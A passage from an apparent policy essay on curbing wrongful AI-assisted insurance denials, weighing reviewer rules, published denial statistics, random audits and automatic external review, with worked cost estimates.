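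Requiring a clinician's signature makes a licensed person answerable for the decision and leaves a record of who made it. In California, a denial sent to a doctor must include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. Records of this kind helped reporters expose Cigna's batch denials, but such records do little good if no regulator has to look at them.

This is a good reason to keep the signature, since without it software could refuse care and nobody would be answerable. But it doesn't answer Green's main objection, because a signature isn't evidence that the review was any good.

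### What Mello and Ziegler propose

Mello and colleagues propose requiring insurers to attest that they use AI only to approve straightforward requests. A medical professional would assess more complex requests without seeing an AI-written summary or a recommendation to deny. They accept that this would save insurers less time.

Under this rule, Mrs Hall's reviewer would never have seen the summary with the claim that Mrs Hall could walk 150 feet. But the reviewer would have had to find the therapist's notes among 60 pages, and a reviewer in a hurry might stop at the old clinic note. UnitedHealthcare's tool for pointing clinicians to evidence may sometimes help them find what matters. Nobody appears to have tested whether insurers' reviewers make fewer mistakes without such tools, so it would make sense to try the rule on a sample of cases before requiring it everywhere.

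Mello and colleagues also want insurers to test tools before using them, train the staff who use them, and keep checking for invented facts and bias. Tools that could wrongly mark a request as unapprovable would get the closest scrutiny. This oversight may be hard for the largest companies, since one insurer has about 1,000 AI tools. The researchers also want regulators to require insurers to disclose which tools they used and what the results were. Fewer than a quarter of insurers now tell doctors when they have used AI.

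Ziegler emphasises outcomes more than procedure. She wants the Medicare agency to collect and publish each plan's denials by type of service, with the reasons for denials and any reversals, and to penalise plans for inaccurate denials. She also wants letters that explain how the criteria applied to the individual patient, and grants for community groups that help people appeal. In the 2023 KFF survey, 61 percent of people with Medicare did not know which government agency could help with a coverage problem.

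Her proposals would help with errors that reviewers can't catch however carefully they read. If a plan's walking limit is stricter than Medicare's rules, a letter that states the limit gives Mrs Hall's doctor something specific to challenge. But to penalize inaccurate denials, someone has to establish which denials were inaccurate, and the statistics she wants published aren't enough to show this.

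Ziegler also hopes that people will use the figures to avoid plans that deny a lot of care. They might, but a plan known for approving long nursing stays would also attract people who expect to need them. The plan could lose money unless Medicare's payments fully covered the extra cost of their care.

### The first public figures

The figures that insurers began publishing in March 2026 provide a small part of what Ziegler wants, because readers can use them to calculate an individual insurer's overall denial rate. Select Health's figures for one Medicare Advantage contract, for example, imply that it denied 5.7 percent of non-urgent requests.

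An overall denial rate can hide a large change in one service. Suppose an insurer receives 100,000 requests a year, 1,000 of them for nursing facilities, and its denial rate for those facilities rises from 2 to 12 percent. The 100 extra denials raise the overall rate by only 0.1 percentage points. A family choosing a plan for someone like Mrs Hall would probably not notice the change.

Medicare Advantage insurers also publish these figures by contract, and one contract can include several plans for different groups of people. The figures omit peer-to-peer calls, the reasons for denials, and the role of software.

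The Medicare agency has resisted more detailed reports, partly because it thinks patients would find them overwhelming and not use them. Ziegler replies that the agency could add a few simple measures to the website where people compare plans, or let outside groups present the data. A legal-aid organisation in New York has already turned state reports on long-term care plans into interactive charts.

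Some states have gone further, including Maryland, which now requires quarterly reports of denials and lets its insurance commissioner investigate large increases. Washington's annual figure on AI-aided denials is the most relevant to automated denials, but it depends on what insurers count as aided. An insurer whose software only selects cases for clinicians might report that AI aided none of its denials. To make the figure useful, the state would have to count denials in those cases and compare their reversal rate on appeal with that of other denials of the same service.

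### Changing how reviewers work

An insurer could require the reviewer to record her own decision before she sees the software's, to keep a score or summary from shaping her reading of the file. The evidence that this would help is modest. The dermatology physicians in the experiment by Chanda and colleagues answered on their own first, yet the system's advice still led them to abandon some right answers. The requirement would at least make it possible to count how often reviewers change an approval to a denial after seeing the software's advice, which insurers don't report now.

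The main expense is physician time. UnitedHealthcare's tests suggest that reviewing a file takes about eight minutes longer without a tool like the company's. If a physician costs an insurer $150 an hour (an invented figure), each review without the tool costs about $20 more. That is small compared with the price of a nursing stay but large compared with the price of a cheap blood test.

A minimum review time of, say, five minutes would rule out batch signing like Cigna's. Spending five more minutes on each of the 4.1 million requests that Medicare Advantage insurers denied in 2024 would take about 340,000 hours. At the same hourly cost, that comes to $51 million, or about $1.56 per member. The true cost would be higher because reviewers would also spend the extra time on requests they approve.

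But a reviewer can leave a file open while she does something else, and wrong advice misled the physicians in the Pakistani trial even though they had more than five minutes per case. A requirement that insurers log which documents a reviewer opened would be harder to evade and would provide more information, though the log couldn't show whether she understood them.

Matching reviewers to the specialty of the case should help when a reviewer would otherwise know too little to question the software or the criteria. Henry describes a case in which an insurer rejected as experimental a device for delivering chemotherapy to a patient whose breast cancer had spread to the fluid around her brain. Her oncologist, Barbara McAneny, considered the procedure lifesaving and well established but could not reach another physician to make that case. New Jersey's 2023 law requires reviewing physicians to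 have a background in the condition and the treatment, while some other states require only that the physician be licensed in the state.

The evidence for matching reviewers to cases by specialty is indirect. In the mammography experiment, experienced radiologists were better at resisting wrong suggestions but still often followed them. Matching could also slow decisions in fields with few specialists. Specialists may favour their own field's procedures, which might help explain why some independent reviewers in California approved heart procedures before patients had tried medicines. A reasonable compromise would be to require a specialist only when the treating doctor disputes the criteria or the diagnosis is rare.

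Separating pay from denials would reduce the pressure on reviewers to agree with the software. Federal rules under the Affordable Care Act already forbid private plans from hiring, paying or promoting reviewers according to how likely they are to support denials. The CVS documents and the reports about naviHealth's targets are good reasons for concern, but no study seems to have compared the decisions of reviewers who are paid in different ways.

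Changing a bonus formula is easy, but enforcing the change is hard because a manager can set a target for shorter stays without mentioning denials. Regulators would need access to performance reviews and disciplinary records like those that UnitedHealth has to produce in court. The insurer would still save money on each denial, and paying a contractor for its refusals, as Medicare's 2026 trial does, would give the whole company the incentive that the new formula removed for its employees.

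### Finding the mistakes nobody appeals

Random audits would catch some wrong denials of care for patients who never appeal. The inspector general's 2022 study showed that such audits are possible and can identify the causes of wrong denials, including criteria stricter than Medicare's. An auditor needs roughly 480 files per insurer to estimate an error rate of about 13 percent to within 3 points. A first reading would cost $36,000 at half an hour per file and $150 an hour. Panels for disputed cases and calls to hospitals about missing facts would add to that, but the total would still be small for a large insurer.

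Audits change behaviour only if mistakes are expensive. If an insurer saves $2,000 on each wrong denial and auditors check 1 percent of its denials, the fine for each mistake they find has to reach

$2,000 ÷ 0.01 = $200,000

before the insurer stops gaining. A regulator could avoid such large fines by applying the audit's error rate to all of the insurer's denials. If an insurer issued 100,000 denials and the audit put the error rate between 10 and 16 percent, charging $2,000 for each of the 10,000 errors implied by the lower figure would cost it $20 million. Insurers would contest close clinical judgments, so such a penalty should probably count only denials that a panel agreed were wrong.

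Automatic external review would help patients who are too ill or too discouraged to appeal. Even in Medicare Advantage, a case now reaches the outside reviewer only if someone has filed an internal appeal. In the earlier worked example, about 60 of 100 wrong denials remained after peer-to-peer calls. If all 60 went to an outside reviewer who caught half of them, the process would correct about 70 of the 100 instead of 45.

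Half may be optimistic, because a patient who appeals often sends a letter that points out the error, while an automatic review might start with only the insurer's file. Automatic review would also be expensive. If each review cost $300 (also an invented figure), reviewing all 4.1 million Medicare Advantage denials would cost about $1.2 billion a year, or $37.50 per member.

Limiting the reviews to the most serious decisions would cost far less. The insurers in the inspector general's 2026 reports denied about 12,600 requests for rehabilitation facilities and long-term care hospitals in June 2024. At that rate, reviewing a year's denials would cost about $45 million. The reviews would have to finish within days, since a patient can't wait in a hospital bed for a month.

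Reporting overturned denials to the software's developers addresses recurring errors. California already requires health plans to review their tools periodically and revise them for accuracy. The best evidence that tracing an error can help comes from the inspector general's audit, in which a payment-system fault led one insurer to find other requests with the same problem. No study seems to have measured whether such feedback makes coverage software more accurate.

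The feedback needs to include the reason for each reversal. If an insurer gave in only to protect its star rating, treating the original denial as a mistake could train the software to approve care that doesn't meet the rules. If a reviewer misread a note, the developers need to know which note and what she should have learned from it. Recording this takes staff time on every reversal, and staff then have to search past denials for the same fault. Mrs Hall's plan, for example, would have to look for other patients whose summaries described how well they could walk before they broke a hip.
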